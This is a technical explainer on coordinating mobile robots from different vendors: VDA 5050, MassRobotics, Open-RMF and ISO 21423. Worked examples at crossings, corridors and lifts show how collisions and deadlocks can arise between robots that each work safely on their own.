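The robot must send a state message at least every 30 seconds and whenever certain events occur, such as passing a node, picking up a load, starting or stopping driving, or detecting an error. The message includes the robot's order, the nodes and edges still ahead, its battery charge and, if it can locate itself, its position. It also shows whether someone has pressed an emergency stop and whether anything is in the robot's protective field.

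A robot driving at 1.5 m/s along a long edge without any events can cover 45 metres between two reports, so the position fleet control has for it may be well out of date. The optional topic for position updates can supply positions between reports. The integrator decides how often robots use it.

Errors have four levels, which differ in what the robot can still do.

| Level | Example | Can it continue its order? | Can it take a new order? |
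|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dirty laser scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent | Low battery | Yes | Yes |
| Critical | The load it should pick up is not there | No | Yes |
| Fatal | The robot no longer knows its position | No | No, a person has to intervene |

For fleet control, the most important difference is between critical and fatal errors. Fleet control can send a robot with a critical error somewhere else, but a robot with a fatal error stays where it is until someone comes. The robot doesn't delete its order because of an error at any level, so fleet control has to cancel or replace the order.

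### When the connection drops

A robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps following its order until it reaches the last released node. VDA gives no reason for this rule, but stopping at every gap in the Wi-Fi would leave robots standing wherever the signal is weak, possibly in a doorway. The robot can still stop for a person because its scanners and brakes do not depend on the network.

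When a robot first connects to the broker, it leaves a message that MQTT calls a "last will". If the regular signals between robot and broker stop, the broker publishes this message, and fleet control receives the status "connection broken". The status arrives after a delay, during which the robot may keep moving. The message cannot include the robot's current position because the robot wrote it when it first connected.

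Fleet control must therefore keep the robot's whole base reserved, even though the robot is no longer sending reports. The robot may have reached its decision point, or it may have stopped halfway because someone left a pallet in the aisle. If fleet control gave the space to another robot after a fixed time, it would be assuming, without confirmation, that the first robot had reached its decision point.

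Whoever plans the routes should also put decision points only where a robot can stand for a long time without causing trouble, such as just before the crossing, and not in the middle of it or in front of an emergency exit. If the fleet control crashes, every line-guided robot on the site will drive to the end of its base and wait there.

### Robots that plan their own paths

Vendor A's forklifts follow fixed lines, so orders made of nodes and edges suit them. Vendor B's AMRs could follow the same kind of order, but they would lose much of their ability to steer around obstacles. VDA 5050 now has three ways to give them more freedom.

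A **corridor** is a strip on either side of an edge within which the robot may leave its line to avoid an obstacle. (The term is unrelated to the narrow corridor at the example site.) Version 2.1.0 introduced corridors. Under version 3.0.0, a robot may use a corridor freely unless fleet control has marked it as needing permission. If the robot is outside the strip, it must stop and report a critical error.

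By default, the corridor's limits apply to the robot's centre, not its outline. An AMR 0.8 metres wide, in a corridor that extends 0.5 metres to the left, can therefore reach 0.9 metres to the left of its line. If fleet control allows for only 0.5 metres, it may send a forklift through space that the AMR can occupy. The order can apply the limits to the outline instead, but then this AMR can move only 10 centimetres sideways.

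**Shared paths** are new in version 3.0.0. A freely navigating robot must include two paths in each state message. The longer one covers at least its current base. The shorter one covers the area its sensors can observe and gives an estimated arrival time for each point. Fleet control can use them to predict that an AMR will enter an aisle just as a forklift does. But outside certain zones the robot may change its plan at any moment, so a shared path is a forecast and not a booking.

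The other main addition that VDA (2026) describes is **zones**, which are areas with rules for every robot that supports zones. Fleet control defines the zones and sends them to the robots, which plan their own routes between nodes within those rules. Some of the ten zone types prohibit entry, limit speed, or require the robot to follow fixed lines or perform an action, such as sounding a horn. Others set a direction of travel or make the robot more or less likely to route through an area.

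Two types of zone require permission from fleet control. A robot may enter a *release zone* only after fleet control grants it access. In a *coordinated replanning zone*, the robot needs approval for its path. It can submit several possible paths at once, and if fleet control approves more than one, the robot picks one and withdraws the rest.

A robot must request permission to enter a release zone even if its order already includes released nodes inside it. Fleet control can grant the request, reject it or queue it. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must stay out. A robot that receives no messages normally continues along its base, but it must stop at the edge of the first release zone it has no permission to enter.

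Robots don't have to support zones, and each robot's factsheet lists the zone types it can process, if any. In a mixed fleet, fleet control may therefore have to use a zone to keep one vendor's robots out of an area, and keep another vendor's robots out by not releasing the next node.

### Two robots at the crossing

The crossing at the example site shows how these two methods work together. One of vendor A's forklifts, which does not support zones, carries a pallet along the main aisle. One of vendor B's AMRs approaches on the side aisle, and for B's robots the crossing is a release zone.

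The forklift's route has five nodes, M1 to M5. M2 is just before the crossing, M3 is in the middle of it, and M4 is well beyond it. The AMR's route has two nodes, S1 before the crossing and S2 after it. The table leaves out most of the fields in real messages.

| Time | Message | Simplified content | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Order to forklift A | Order 17, update 0. Base: M1, M2. Horizon: M3, M4 | A may drive as far as M2 |
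| 10:00:02 | Order to AMR B | Order 42, update 0. Base: S1, S2 | B may drive to S2, but needs permission for the crossing |
| 10:00:08 | State of B | Request 7: access to the crossing. Status: requested | B approaches but may not enter |
| 10:00:09 | State of A | Last node: M1. New base requested: yes | A will soon have to slow down |
| 10:00:09 | Response to B | Request 7: queued | B stops before the crossing |
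| 10:00:10 | Order update to A | Order 17, update 1. Base: M2, M3, M4. Horizon: M5 | A may drive through the crossing |
| 10:00:11 | State of A | Order 17, update 1 | Fleet control can see that the update arrived |
| 10:00:20 | State of A | Last node: M4 | A has passed the crossing |
| 10:00:20 | Response to B | Request 7: granted until 10:00:50 | B may enter |
| 10:00:21 | State of B | Request 7. Status: granted | B drives through the crossing |
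| 10:00:29 | State of B | No active requests | The crossing is free again |

This fleet control gives priority to loaded forklifts, perhaps because they take longer to stop and start again, so it sent A first. A first-come, first-served rule would have sent B first, because B's request arrived a second earlier. VDA 5050 allows either rule.

The positions of the nodes matter too. A robot decides for itself when it has passed a node, based on a reference point on the robot rather than its whole outline. If M4 were only a metre beyond the crossing, A could report passing M4 while its rear was still in B's way. B's report is better evidence, because a robot counts as having left a release zone only when no part of it or its load remains inside.

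Suppose A loses its connection at 10:00:12. It keeps driving towards M4 and will probably arrive at about 10:00:20, but it might stop in the middle of the crossing for a pedestrian. Fleet control cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to keep B in the queue until A reconnects or someone goes to check. If it let B in anyway, only the robots' scanners could prevent a collision.

If the network loses the 10:00:10 update instead, A stops at M2. Fleet control can safely resend the update, because a robot that already has it will ignore the copy. Fleet control treats the crossing as taken until it knows A's position, since the first copy might have arrived.

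A third problem would arise if B's delivery became urgent at 10:00:11. Fleet control might try to cancel A's order and let B go first. But A is line-guided, so it may continue to the next suitable node before stopping, and that node could be M3, in the middle of the crossing. Letting A pass would usually be quicker.

### When a permission ends early

In the table, B gives up its permission by leaving the crossing. A permission can also expire, or fleet control can revoke it.

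Request 7 expires at 10:00:50. If B is still outside the zone at that time, it must not enter without a new permission. If a pedestrian has held it up inside, fleet control can extend the permission by sending a later expiry time. Otherwise B reports a warning and follows the zone's setting, which can be to stop, continue along its path, or evacuate the zone. The default is to stop. At a crossing this is the worst option because the robot would block both aisles, so "continue" is probably the better setting there.

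Unlike revocation, expiry works without a connection, because the robot can compare the expiry time with its own clock. But that clock has to agree with fleet control's. If B's clock is five seconds slow, B may still enter up to five seconds after fleet control considers the permission over.

A message revoking a permission may never reach the robot. Suppose fleet control revokes request 7 at 10:00:21, just as B starts moving, to let another forklift through. If fleet control immediately released the crossing to the forklift and the network lost the revocation, B would still treat its permission as valid and drive in. VDA therefore requires fleet control to treat a revoked permission as still granted until the robot's own state message shows it as revoked. As with the base, fleet control may not reuse space just because it has sent a message.

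Even the robot's acknowledgement does not prove that the zone is empty. If robot B was already inside and the setting is "stop", it can acknowledge the revocation and still be in the middle of the crossing. Fleet control has to check B's position before it lets the forklift in.

VDA 5050 version 3.0.0 is not entirely consistent about how a robot should report a revoked zone request. The chapter on zones contains both an instruction to remove the request from the state message and a rule that fleet control must wait until the robot marks the request as revoked. A later chapter mostly resolves the conflict by having the robot remove the request if it had not yet entered the zone and mark it as revoked if it had. But fleet control programmed with only the waiting rule could wait forever for a robot that never entered the zone and has correctly removed its request. The field for fleet control's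 answer also has two names, "responseType" in one chapter and "grantType" in another. These errors are easy to correct, and VDA reserves version 3.0.1 for small fixes.

Staff can also erase a permission by taking over a robot. If someone takes over B with its control panel while it is in the crossing, the robot may switch to a mode called "intervened", in which it deletes all its zone requests, even for a zone it is standing in. Its state message then shows no active request, just as if it had left. A fleet control that checks only the list of requests would send the next robot in, but VDA notes that fleet control can keep tracking the first robot's position.

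### What VDA 5050 excludes

VDA lists six subjects that the document does not cover, two of them practical. The first is interfaces to lifts, doors, other IT systems and anything else that isn't a robot, so linking two vendors' fleet controls requires a different interface. The second is project management, commissioning and acceptance tests. The other four have more to do with whether a mixed fleet is safe.

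The document sets no safety requirements for individual functions, operation or the whole system, and it "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". KIT adds that the robots have to meet local safety standards separately. Fleet control can send a pause command to every robot on the site, but delivery is best-effort and some robots may never receive it, so the command cannot replace an emergency stop. Similarly, a zone with a speed limit of 1.2 m/s beside the new rack would slow B's AMRs only through their navigation software, which is not a safety function.

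VDA excludes traffic management logic from its standard. This covers the strategies, algorithms and decision-making for coordinating traffic, such as those for routing, prioritisation, congestion and deadlocks. Fleet control has to resolve deadlocks, but the supplier chooses the method. Buyers comparing two conforming products therefore have to compare how well each manages traffic, for instance with a simulation of their own floor.

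VDA 5050 does not divide responsibility for planning, operation, maintenance or safety among operators, integrators, vehicle manufacturers and fleet control providers. If A and B block the crossing because M4 is too close to it, the parties have to settle in their contracts who was responsible for noticing.

The document does not specify how to secure communication or protect data, and leaves security to the broker's configuration. It does include a command for installing new security certificates on a robot. It warns that the robot cannot verify who sent this command, and therefore requires a secure connection for the download.

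## What happens when each vendor keeps its own controller?

VDA 5050 helps only where every vendor lets another company's software direct its robots, and many sites don't have that option. *The State of Open RMF*, a slide deck from the robotics developers' conference ROSCon, gives the usual reasons. Vendors have their own fleet management tools, allow outsiders different degrees of control, and may leave installation and maintenance to different integrators. The example warehouse would then keep both A's and B's fleet controllers, which would need some way to share the crossing, the corridor and the lift.

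### MassRobotics: reports without orders

When each vendor keeps its own controller, the simplest approach is for the robots to report what they are doing. MassRobotics, a robotics consortium in Massachusetts, formed a working group of robot makers and customers in 2020 to write a standard for these reports. Version 1.0 came out in May 2021 (Demaitre, 2021, *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots*).

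The standard has two kinds of message. A setup message introduces the robot, and status messages then report its current state and destination. MassRobotics says the group discussed data such as the robot's maker, model, dimensions, unique identifier and location, and whether it is active and available. The group also discussed common reference points, because locations are useful to others only if all robots measure them from the same points. According to MassRobotics, people can also take part if they carry a mobile device that shares their position.

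The messages are in JSON, as in VDA 5050, but travel over WebSockets, which keep a connection open so either program can send at any time. A customer can use the messages to show all its robots on one screen. MassRobotics says the standard is "not trying to make decisions and send instructions to robots".

Suppose one of B's AMRs reports that it is heading for the lift. A's fleet control can hold its forklift back at the entrance to the corridor or ignore the report, but it can't send the AMR a request to wait. If both vendors program their robots to give way, the two may wait for each other at opposite ends, and if neither does, they meet in the middle. Reporting is still better than keeping two separate booking lists, because at least one of the systems can detect the conflict in advance. The rule for which robot goes first has to come from somewhere else.

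A receiving program also can't count on getting every piece of data. Tom Ryden, the head of MassRobotics, told Demaitre that robots need not broadcast information they don't have. Makers check their own compliance. MassRobotics (2022) tells them to send messages to a test receiver, correct any formatting errors, email the consortium and put a badge on their robots. The badge therefore indicates that a robot's messages are well formed, but not how the robot behaves in a corridor.

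The customers wanted more than this. FedEx, Procter & Gamble and DHL told the working group they needed a common management system to coordinate missions across fleets. The group started with the easiest part and left task management and shared chargers for later.

A second version, in preparation by 2022, was to cover charging, according to Demaitre and Contreras (2022) in *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week*. Robotics 24/7's *What Is the MassRobotics AMR Interoperability Standard?* also describes a planned interface for communicating missions, so that robots would not all crowd onto one route. Logistics Viewpoints mentions an "InterOp Facilitator", a program that would pass messages between robots and fleet managers. It is unclear whether version 2.0 was released, so a buyer who sees the badge should assume version 1.0.

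Work on a successor seems to be under way. In TechNewsWorld's *Robotics framework aims to prevent conflicts in shared spaces*, Andrew Singletary, chief executive of 3Laws, says of a new framework that "we want robots to signal what they are trying to do". A destination already partly shows what a robot is trying to do, but A's fleet control can't use it to determine when B's AMR will enter the corridor.

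### Open-RMF: a shared schedule

Open-RMF, an open-source coordinator, adds timing and a way to settle conflicts. A program called a fleet adapter connects each vendor's controller to it.

The core is a shared traffic schedule where every fleet posts its robots' intended trajectories. A trajectory includes time as well as place, so two robots can use the same stretch of floor a minute apart without a conflict.

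The fleets don't need a common route map for this. A developer explains in *Do all fleet adapters share the same graph?* that the schedule stores each prediction as a series of short, connected curves. Along each curve, each coordinate is a cubic function of time, a + bt + ct² + dt³, and the developer argues that such curves can approximate any realistic motion. A's fixed tracks and B's free paths take the same form, so the software can test whether two robots would come too close at any moment. If so, the two fleets start a negotiation.

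The ROSCon slides compare the negotiation to conflict-based search, a standard method for planning routes for many robots. That method first plans each robot's route as if it were alone. If two routes conflict, it tries two alternatives: one robot avoids the disputed space at that time while the other keeps its plan, or the reverse. It repeats this for any new conflicts and compares the results.

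Open-RMF keeps one schedule for the whole site as a common record, but each fleet has its own negotiator, software that, according to Open-RMF's *Class Negotiator*, responds when a conflict arises. In the forum thread *Custom RMF package development*, rocker12121 called Open-RMF "purely centralized", and a developer replied that it is "decentralized first and foremost". The developer's description is fair as far as decisions go.

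### Two fleets and one narrow corridor

Suppose the corridor at the example site is 24 metres long. One of A's forklifts is bringing a pallet to the lift at 1.0 m/s, so it takes 24 seconds to drive through the corridor. One of B's AMRs is about to ride down from the packing floor and drive out through the same corridor at 1.2 m/s, which takes 20 seconds. One lift trip takes 30 seconds, including the doors.

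Both fleets post their trajectories. The forklift plans to enter the corridor in 30 seconds, and the AMR plans to leave the lift in 40. They would meet in about 46 seconds, roughly 16 metres from the main aisle.

Open-RMF has separate messages for each step of a negotiation, which ROS's *rmf_traffic_msgs* lists by name. They include a notice, a proposal, a rejection, a forfeit and a conclusion. In simplified form, the negotiation could run as follows:

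1. Both fleets receive a notice of the conflict.
2. A proposes its original plan. B's negotiator looks for a plan that fits around it, and finds that the AMR would have to stay upstairs until the forklift has come up.
3. B proposes its original plan. A's negotiator finds that the forklift could wait in the main aisle until the AMR is out.
4. The negotiation concludes with one of the two combinations, and both fleets post their new trajectories.

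The table gives times in seconds after the notice.

| Plan | Forklift enters corridor | Forklift reaches lift | AMR leaves lift | AMR leaves corridor | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans, in conflict | 30 | 54 | 40 | 60 | – |
| AMR first | 60 | 84 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Forklift first | 30 | 54 | 114 | 134 | 74 |

If the site's rule is to minimize total delay, the AMR goes first. The forklift-first plan is slow mainly because the AMR can't take the lift until the forklift has finished with it. But the user may care more about pallets than bins. If a second of forklift delay counts three times as much as a second of AMR delay, the total weighted delay is 90 with the AMR first and 74 with the forklift first, so the forklift goes first. Someone has to choose that weight, and both vendors have a stake in the choice.

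A also has to propose a point in the main aisle where the forklift can wait and leave the AMR room to pass. If the forklift stops at the mouth of the corridor, the AMR can't get out.

A fleet may be unable or unwilling to change its plans. The Open-RMF documentation lists a "simple" negotiator and a "stubborn" one, which presumably keeps to its own plan. If A used the stubborn negotiator everywhere, B's AMRs would do all the waiting. If B used it too, neither fleet would offer to wait, so negotiating would be pointless.

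An agreement also depends on predictions. Suppose the AMR goes first and a pedestrian holds it up in the corridor for 20 seconds. If the forklift still enters at second 60, as agreed, the two will meet. The fleets need to update the schedule and perhaps negotiate again. It is safer for the forklift to wait until the AMR has left the corridor than to enter at a set time. *Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation*, a proposal for Open-RMF's future design, would write such conditions into each robot's plan and have each robot continuously report how far along its plan it is.

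### How much control each vendor allows

The negotiation above assumes that both vendors let Open-RMF influence their robots. The proposal distinguishes three degrees of control.

| Type of robot | What Open-RMF receives | What it can tell the robot to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Where the robot is going | Nothing |
| Traffic-light | The path it is following | Pause and resume |
| Routable | Its destination and progress | Take a different route |

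If B's AMRs were read-only, A's forklifts would have to make way for them every time. If A's forklifts were read-only too, Open-RMF could predict that the robots would meet in the corridor but could not prevent it.

Traffic-light control depends on the timing of the pause command. If the command takes two seconds to arrive, a robot driving at 1.5 m/s travels another 3 metres, which is enough to put it inside the corridor. A command that arrives too early can stop the robot where another one needs to pass. The proposal therefore recommends telling the robot in advance how far it may drive, which is the idea behind the base in VDA 5050.

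Open-RMF has tended to treat routable AMRs as AGVs that may stray slightly from their line, so the AMRs can't make full use of their ability to steer around obstacles. The proposal would give each AMR a "safe zone", a map on which the space allocated to other robots is blocked. AGVs would get only a narrow strip along their tracks, which leaves more room for the AMRs. An AMR could plan freely inside its zone and would request a new plan if a change in the zone cut it off from its next target.

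Open-RMF's developers also want it to work with the other standards. Under the proposal, it could act as the fleet control for robots that use VDA 5050. An existing VDA 5050 fleet control could also plan for robots that don't use VDA 5050, and Open-RMF would pass on those plans. Open-RMF could monitor robots that support only the MassRobotics standard, but it couldn't command them unless their maker offers another way to do so, because MassRobotics messages carry no orders.

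The least invasive option, which will appeal to many sites, is to leave a running VDA 5050 system as it is and let Open-RMF read its traffic. But the proposal warns that some deadlocks may be unavoidable when traffic information flows only one way, and it advises having a plan for resolving them. At the example site, the plan might be to have a staff member drive one of the robots back out of the corridor.

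### Shared lifts, doors and chargers

Robots from different fleets compete for equipment as well as floor space. Chakravarty's slides, *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets*, list lifts, parking spots, chargers, tool heads and carts. They describe a program called a "reservation node", which receives from each fleet adapter a list of all the places that would suit its robot.

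Submitting alternatives can help a program avoid conflicts between robots. Suppose one robot can charge at station 1 or station 2, and another fits only station 2. If the flexible robot arrives first and takes station 2, the other has nowhere to charge even though station 1 is free. A program that has both robots' lists of usable stations can send the flexible robot to station 1.

Under the next-generation proposal, if every suitable destination is taken, the robot would wait in a temporary parking spot until a destination is free. In the forum discussion below the proposal, a developer advises against taking a destination away from another robot except as a last resort, because the displaced robot would need a new destination and might displace another robot in turn, and so on through the fleet.

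A lift is harder to share than a charger because a robot has to get out at the other end. The booking has to last from before the robot boards until it has left the lift, and there has to be room for it to leave. In the example, B's AMR should not ride down unless the corridor will be clear. Otherwise, a forklift may be in front of the door when it arrives, waiting for the lift while the AMR waits for the corridor.

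The lift and the corridor should therefore be booked together. A coordinator above A's and B's fleet controls could do this. Neither fleet control could do it alone, even with its own connection to the lift, because each has only its own robots' bookings for the corridor.

Automatic doors are simpler, since a robot on the wrong side can usually wait, but even a short wait disrupts the schedule. The developer in the forum discussion suggests a delay message that includes how far the robot can get, why it is held up, and when it is likely to continue. If a door or lift is broken, the delay may have no expected end. The planner would then have to assume that the robot might never move, and route the other robots around it.

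### ISO 21423

ISO 21423 is the first international standard for these connections. It covers communication between two or more of the following: industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers, and other equipment and software at the site. The last group includes machines that the robots serve, business planning software, lifts, alarm systems and automatic doors.

This scope is much broader than that of VDA 5050. It seems to include messages between A's fleet manager and B's, which the example site lacks. But the standard contains no safety or navigation requirements, so conforming to it wouldn't show that a fleet reacts safely to an alarm message or that either fleet plans sensible routes.

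ISO sells the full text of ISO 21423, and the public documents leave out much of its content. *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post based on trade press coverage, describes a common way for robots to report their position, speed, condition and availability for tasks. According to *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026), an AI-generated summary on a French news site, the trade association A3 announced the standard without specifying the protocol, the messages or any certification scheme.

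DIN's *Robotics* dates the start of work on the standard to July 2023 and lists drafts from July 2025 and May 2026. The proposal that MTA circulated in 2023 was based on an unnamed "source document", which was probably the MassRobotics standard. The proposal mentioned a draft that a growing number of American users and makers had adopted, and its wording is very close to MassRobotics' own. Both texts list location, speed, direction, health, tasking and availability, and both let people take part through "external mobile devices".

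VDMA reports that European robot makers criticized an American proposal for an ISO interoperability standard, very likely the same proposal. VDMA is not neutral, since it co-publishes VDA 5050, but the European makers had a practical reason to object if they had already built their products around a different interface.

No public document shows how much of the MassRobotics standard survived three years of committee work. The 2023 proposal described a standard that "specifies communication protocols", but the published scope refers to "requirements for communication". The new wording might allow several protocols, perhaps including the one in VDA 5050, or it might just be an editorial change. Until someone publishes a comparison, a buyer can't assume that a robot that supports VDA 5050 also conforms to ISO 21423, or the reverse.

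Other projects may adapt to the new standard. In *Discussion on ISO draft on mobile robot interoperability* (2025), Open Robotics' interoperability interest group announced that it would align its work with ISO 21423 as closely as possible. O'Shei is more sceptical about the vendors, who could use the standard only to export data and keep traffic management inside their own closed systems. A's and B's fleets would then both conform to the standard, but their robots would still meet in the corridor without shared traffic management.

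### The four approaches compared

| | Who decides | What is shared | What happens on silence | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | One fleet control | Orders, permissions and robot states | The robot drives to the end of its base, or stops earlier at a release zone it may not enter | Safety, traffic management methods, lifts and doors |
| MassRobotics 1.0 | Each vendor's own software | Identity, status and destination | Others have only the last report | Safety, orders and task management |
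| Open-RMF | The fleets, by negotiation | Intended trajectories and proposals | Depends on the set-up; a proposed delay message would keep the robot's space blocked | Control over read-only robots |
| ISO 21423 | Not in the public scope | Messages among robots, fleet managers and site equipment | Not in the public scope | Safety and navigation |

Separate controllers compare worst with VDA 5050 when a robot stops reporting. VDA 5050 has explicit rules for a lost connection, so fleet control can work out how far the robot might have driven. A MassRobotics report doesn't limit how far that could be. If B's AMR last reported its position ten seconds ago at 1.2 m/s, it could be anywhere within 12 metres of that point, or further if it has sped up. Open-RMF's message list includes heartbeats, which are regular signals that a program is still running. A missing heartbeat can show that a program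 has stopped, but someone still has to decide how long to keep the corridor blocked.

### Central control or negotiation?

The main argument for central control is that one program has all the plans. It can compare routes across the whole floor, book the lift and the corridor together, and hold back a robot early to prevent a jam several minutes later. Van Duijkeren and colleagues consider existing route-planning algorithms fast enough for typical factories, and cite methods that can change the order of robots after a delay without creating a deadlock. VDA 5050 is intended to support up to a few thousand vehicles. The user also has one supplier to call when robots jam, and can replace that supplier without replacing the robots.

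A central program requires every vendor to accept orders from outside, and some vendors design their robots to work differently. The robot maker AGILOX, whose vehicles coordinate without a central computer, objected to VDA 5050 on these grounds, according to ABI Research's *MassRobotics Protocol Represents a Vendor-led Solution to Interoperability*. A central program is also a single point of failure for the site's traffic. Customers may also not want to give up a vendor's own fleet control, which often contains years of work on how to use its robots well, such as how to choose which forklift takes each pallet.

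Negotiation lets each vendor keep that software and its own route map. Vendor B can join years after vendor A without anyone rebuilding A's system, if somebody writes an adapter. But the outcome depends on how well each fleet predicts its robots' movements and how readily it changes its plans. Customers will judge vendor A by how quickly its forklifts deliver, so A has an incentive to make them give way as little as possible. A central program may also favour one vendor, especially if that vendor wrote it. With either approach, the user needs to set the priorities and check that the software follows them.

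Open-RMF already keeps a common schedule, and its next-generation proposal would add one central program to settle conflicts over destinations and another to plan routes for robots that accept them. Developers could replace each part separately, so a site could centralise some decisions and leave others to the fleets.

There is little evidence on how well either approach performs. FedEx planned to test the MassRobotics standard at a Memphis facility in 2021, and a trade event in October 2022 included demonstrations of both it and VDA 5050. Such demonstrations show that robots from different makers can exchange messages. MassRobotics also describes a healthcare project in which fleet managers exchange messages through a system that settles traffic conflicts, much as in Open-RMF, but gives no results. To compare the approaches, a site would need to run both with the same robots and workload,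 and measure deliveries, waiting time and how often a person had to free a stuck robot.

Without such figures, the amount of shared floor is probably the best guide to choosing between a coordinator and a single fleet control. At the example site, a coordinator that reserves only the crossing, the corridor and the lift could prevent most of the trouble. If the user later lets B's AMRs carry bins throughout the rack area where A's forklifts work, nearly every trip could conflict with the other fleet, and a single fleet control would become much more attractive.

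## How can robots that are each safe still collide or block one another?

Two robots that conform to ISO 3691-4 can still collide, because the standard's stopping requirement covers a person standing still, but another robot may be moving. They can also block each other permanently even when neither has a fault.

### Two robots meeting head-on

Suppose a forklift from vendor A and an AMR from vendor B drive towards each other along the main aisle, each at 1.5 m/s. Both have a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and decelerate at 1.0 m/s², so each needs 1.575 m to stop. Each robot's scanner detects obstacles up to 1.8 m ahead, so either robot would stop 22.5 cm short of a person standing in the aisle.

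The calculation assumes that the robots approach on the same line, that neither navigation software nor fleet control slows them earlier, and that both scanners detect the other robot's front edge as soon as the gap is 1.8 m. To stop without touching, the robots need 3.15 m between them. They have 1.8 m, or 0.9 m each. Each one covers 0.45 m before its brakes engage, which leaves 0.45 m for braking. Its speed at the moment of contact is:

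√(1.5² − 2 × 1.0 × 0.45) = √1.35 ≈ 1.16 m/s

The robots collide about 0.64 seconds after detection, when each has lost less than a quarter of its speed. The scanners, safety controllers and brakes on both robots have all worked as designed.

Driving more slowly helps if the detection field keeps its length. At 1.07 m/s, two robots with 1.8 m fields could just stop in time. But the field usually shrinks as the robot slows down. A robot at 0.75 m/s needs only 0.51 m to stop, so its maker might set the field at 0.6 m, and two such robots would still hit each other at about 0.64 m/s. To rule out head-on collisions, equal robots need fields twice as long as their stopping distance. Robots with such long fields would also stop for many things they could safely approach, such as a rack at the end of an aisle.

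Normally the layers above the safety functions prevent the collision. Navigation software plans up to about ten seconds ahead, in which time these two robots close a gap of 30 m, so they have plenty of time to slow down or move aside if their sensors have a clear view. A speed limit at a blind corner gives the software more time to react. Fleet control can also keep one robot out of the aisle until the other has left. But these measures are not safety functions and have no performance level. The software that keeps the robots from hitting each other is therefore less rigorously tested than the safety functions that protect a person standing in the aisle.

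### A deadlock at the lift

Suppose vendor A's fleet control has booked the narrow corridor for a forklift, which is now waiting in front of the lift. Vendor B's fleet control has booked the lift for an AMR, which has just ridden down. The forklift can't leave the corridor until it can board the lift, and the AMR can't leave the lift until the corridor is free, so both stay stuck until a person intervenes.

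Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a deadlock requires four conditions to hold at once, often called the Coffman conditions.

| Condition | At the example site | A way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one party can use a resource at a time | The corridor and the lift each have room for one robot | Build a passing bay beside the lift |
| Hold and wait: a party keeps one resource while it waits for another | The forklift occupies the corridor while it waits for the lift | Book both or neither |
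| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | Neither fleet control can order the other's robot to back out | Give one program authority over both robots |
| Circular wait: each party waits for something the next one holds | A waits for B, and B waits for A | Make every robot book the corridor first and the lift second |

Breaking any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. The last is probably the easiest to break here, since it needs no building work and no authority over the other vendor's robots. An AMR upstairs would have to book the corridor before calling the lift, so it would never arrive to find a forklift in the way. However, the corridor would stand empty while the AMR rode down, and both vendors would have to program the same booking order. If B's software books the lift first, the deadlock is possible again.

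A's fleet control may be very good at preventing deadlocks among A's forklifts, and B's may be just as good with its own AMRs. Neither can detect this deadlock between the two fleets, because each has only its own robots' bookings.

One option is to do nothing in advance. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this the "ostrich algorithm". A maintenance team has to find the deadlock and restart the vehicle or the whole system, which can be sensible if deadlocks are rare and staff are close by. The paper also covers Edsger Dijkstra's banker's algorithm, which grants a request only if every party could still finish afterwards, even if each then claimed everything it might need. At the example site, it would refuse B the lift for as long as A holds the corridor and may still need the lift. But it works only if both vendors' possible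 claims are known beforehand.

Industrial systems usually rely on simpler rules, such as admitting one vehicle to a zone at a time. Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, considers these rules explicit and easy to certify, but wasteful of space and slow once there are dozens of tasks to schedule. Cao's alternative, SCALE, divides every route into short movements and calculates the floor area each robot sweeps during each movement, including turns. If two robots' areas overlap, one movement can start only after the other has finished. SCALE ranks all the movements in a single order, and a robot waits only for movements ranked before its own, so robots can't end up waiting for one another in a circle.

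Cao reports no collisions or deadlocks and over 30% more throughput in simulations and in deployments with AGVs and forklifts, including three days in a warehouse. The guarantee covers different kinds of robot, but only those whose movements are in the ranking. If A's forklifts ran under SCALE and B's AMRs did not, an AMR could still block a forklift in a way the ranking doesn't include.

### Collision avoidance that stops robots short of their goals

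Robots can deadlock without any bookings. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that two robots can stop before reaching their goals simply because both avoid collisions. They study control barrier functions, a widely used method that limits how quickly a robot may approach another and lowers that limit as the gap closes.

In the model, each robot has a preferred velocity that points straight at its goal and shrinks as the robot gets closer. The safety rule lets h = D² − Dₛ² shrink no faster than γh per second, where D is the distance between the robots, Dₛ is the safety margin, and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. Each robot enforces half of this limit and picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one.

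The proof places both robots and both goals on one line, with each robot's goal beyond the other robot. It then follows the motion through three phases:

1. The robots are far apart, and both drive at their preferred velocities.
2. The limit begins to restrict one robot, while the other still drives as it prefers.
3. The limit restricts both. From then on, h equals its value at the start of this phase multiplied by e^(−γt).

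Since h never falls below zero, the robots never come closer than the safety margin, but their speed also approaches zero. For example, if the safety margin is 1 m, γ is 1 per second, and the robots are 2 m apart when phase 3 starts, each is driving at 0.375 m/s at that moment. Three seconds later, they are 1.07 m apart and each is moving at about 0.035 m/s.

The robots could pass each other by moving sideways, but the calculation never produces a sideways velocity because both the preferred velocity and the safety correction lie along the line between them. Grover and colleagues compare this to a balance of forces in which the pull towards the goal equals the push away from the other robot. Making one robot more aggressive doesn't help, because it changes only when the phases begin. Robots that two vendors have tuned differently can therefore still reach this deadlock.

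A small random nudge could violate the safety margin, and the robots may fall back into the same deadlock afterward. In the paper's method, the robots instead detect that they have almost stopped while still away from their goals. They then rotate around each other at exactly the safety margin until they have swapped places, and drive on. The paper proves that two robots following this procedure reach their goals without another deadlock.

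For two robots in open space, a deadlock requires exact alignment, which has zero probability of arising at random. Sensor noise made this alignment hard to produce even on purpose, so the two-robot deadlock in the hardware test had to be staged. With three real robots, a deadlock occurred without staging, and someone had to resolve it by hand. The number of possible deadlock arrangements also grows quickly, from one for two robots to four for three and 18 for four. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), an earlier version of the work, finds the same balance of forces in robots with limited acceleration.

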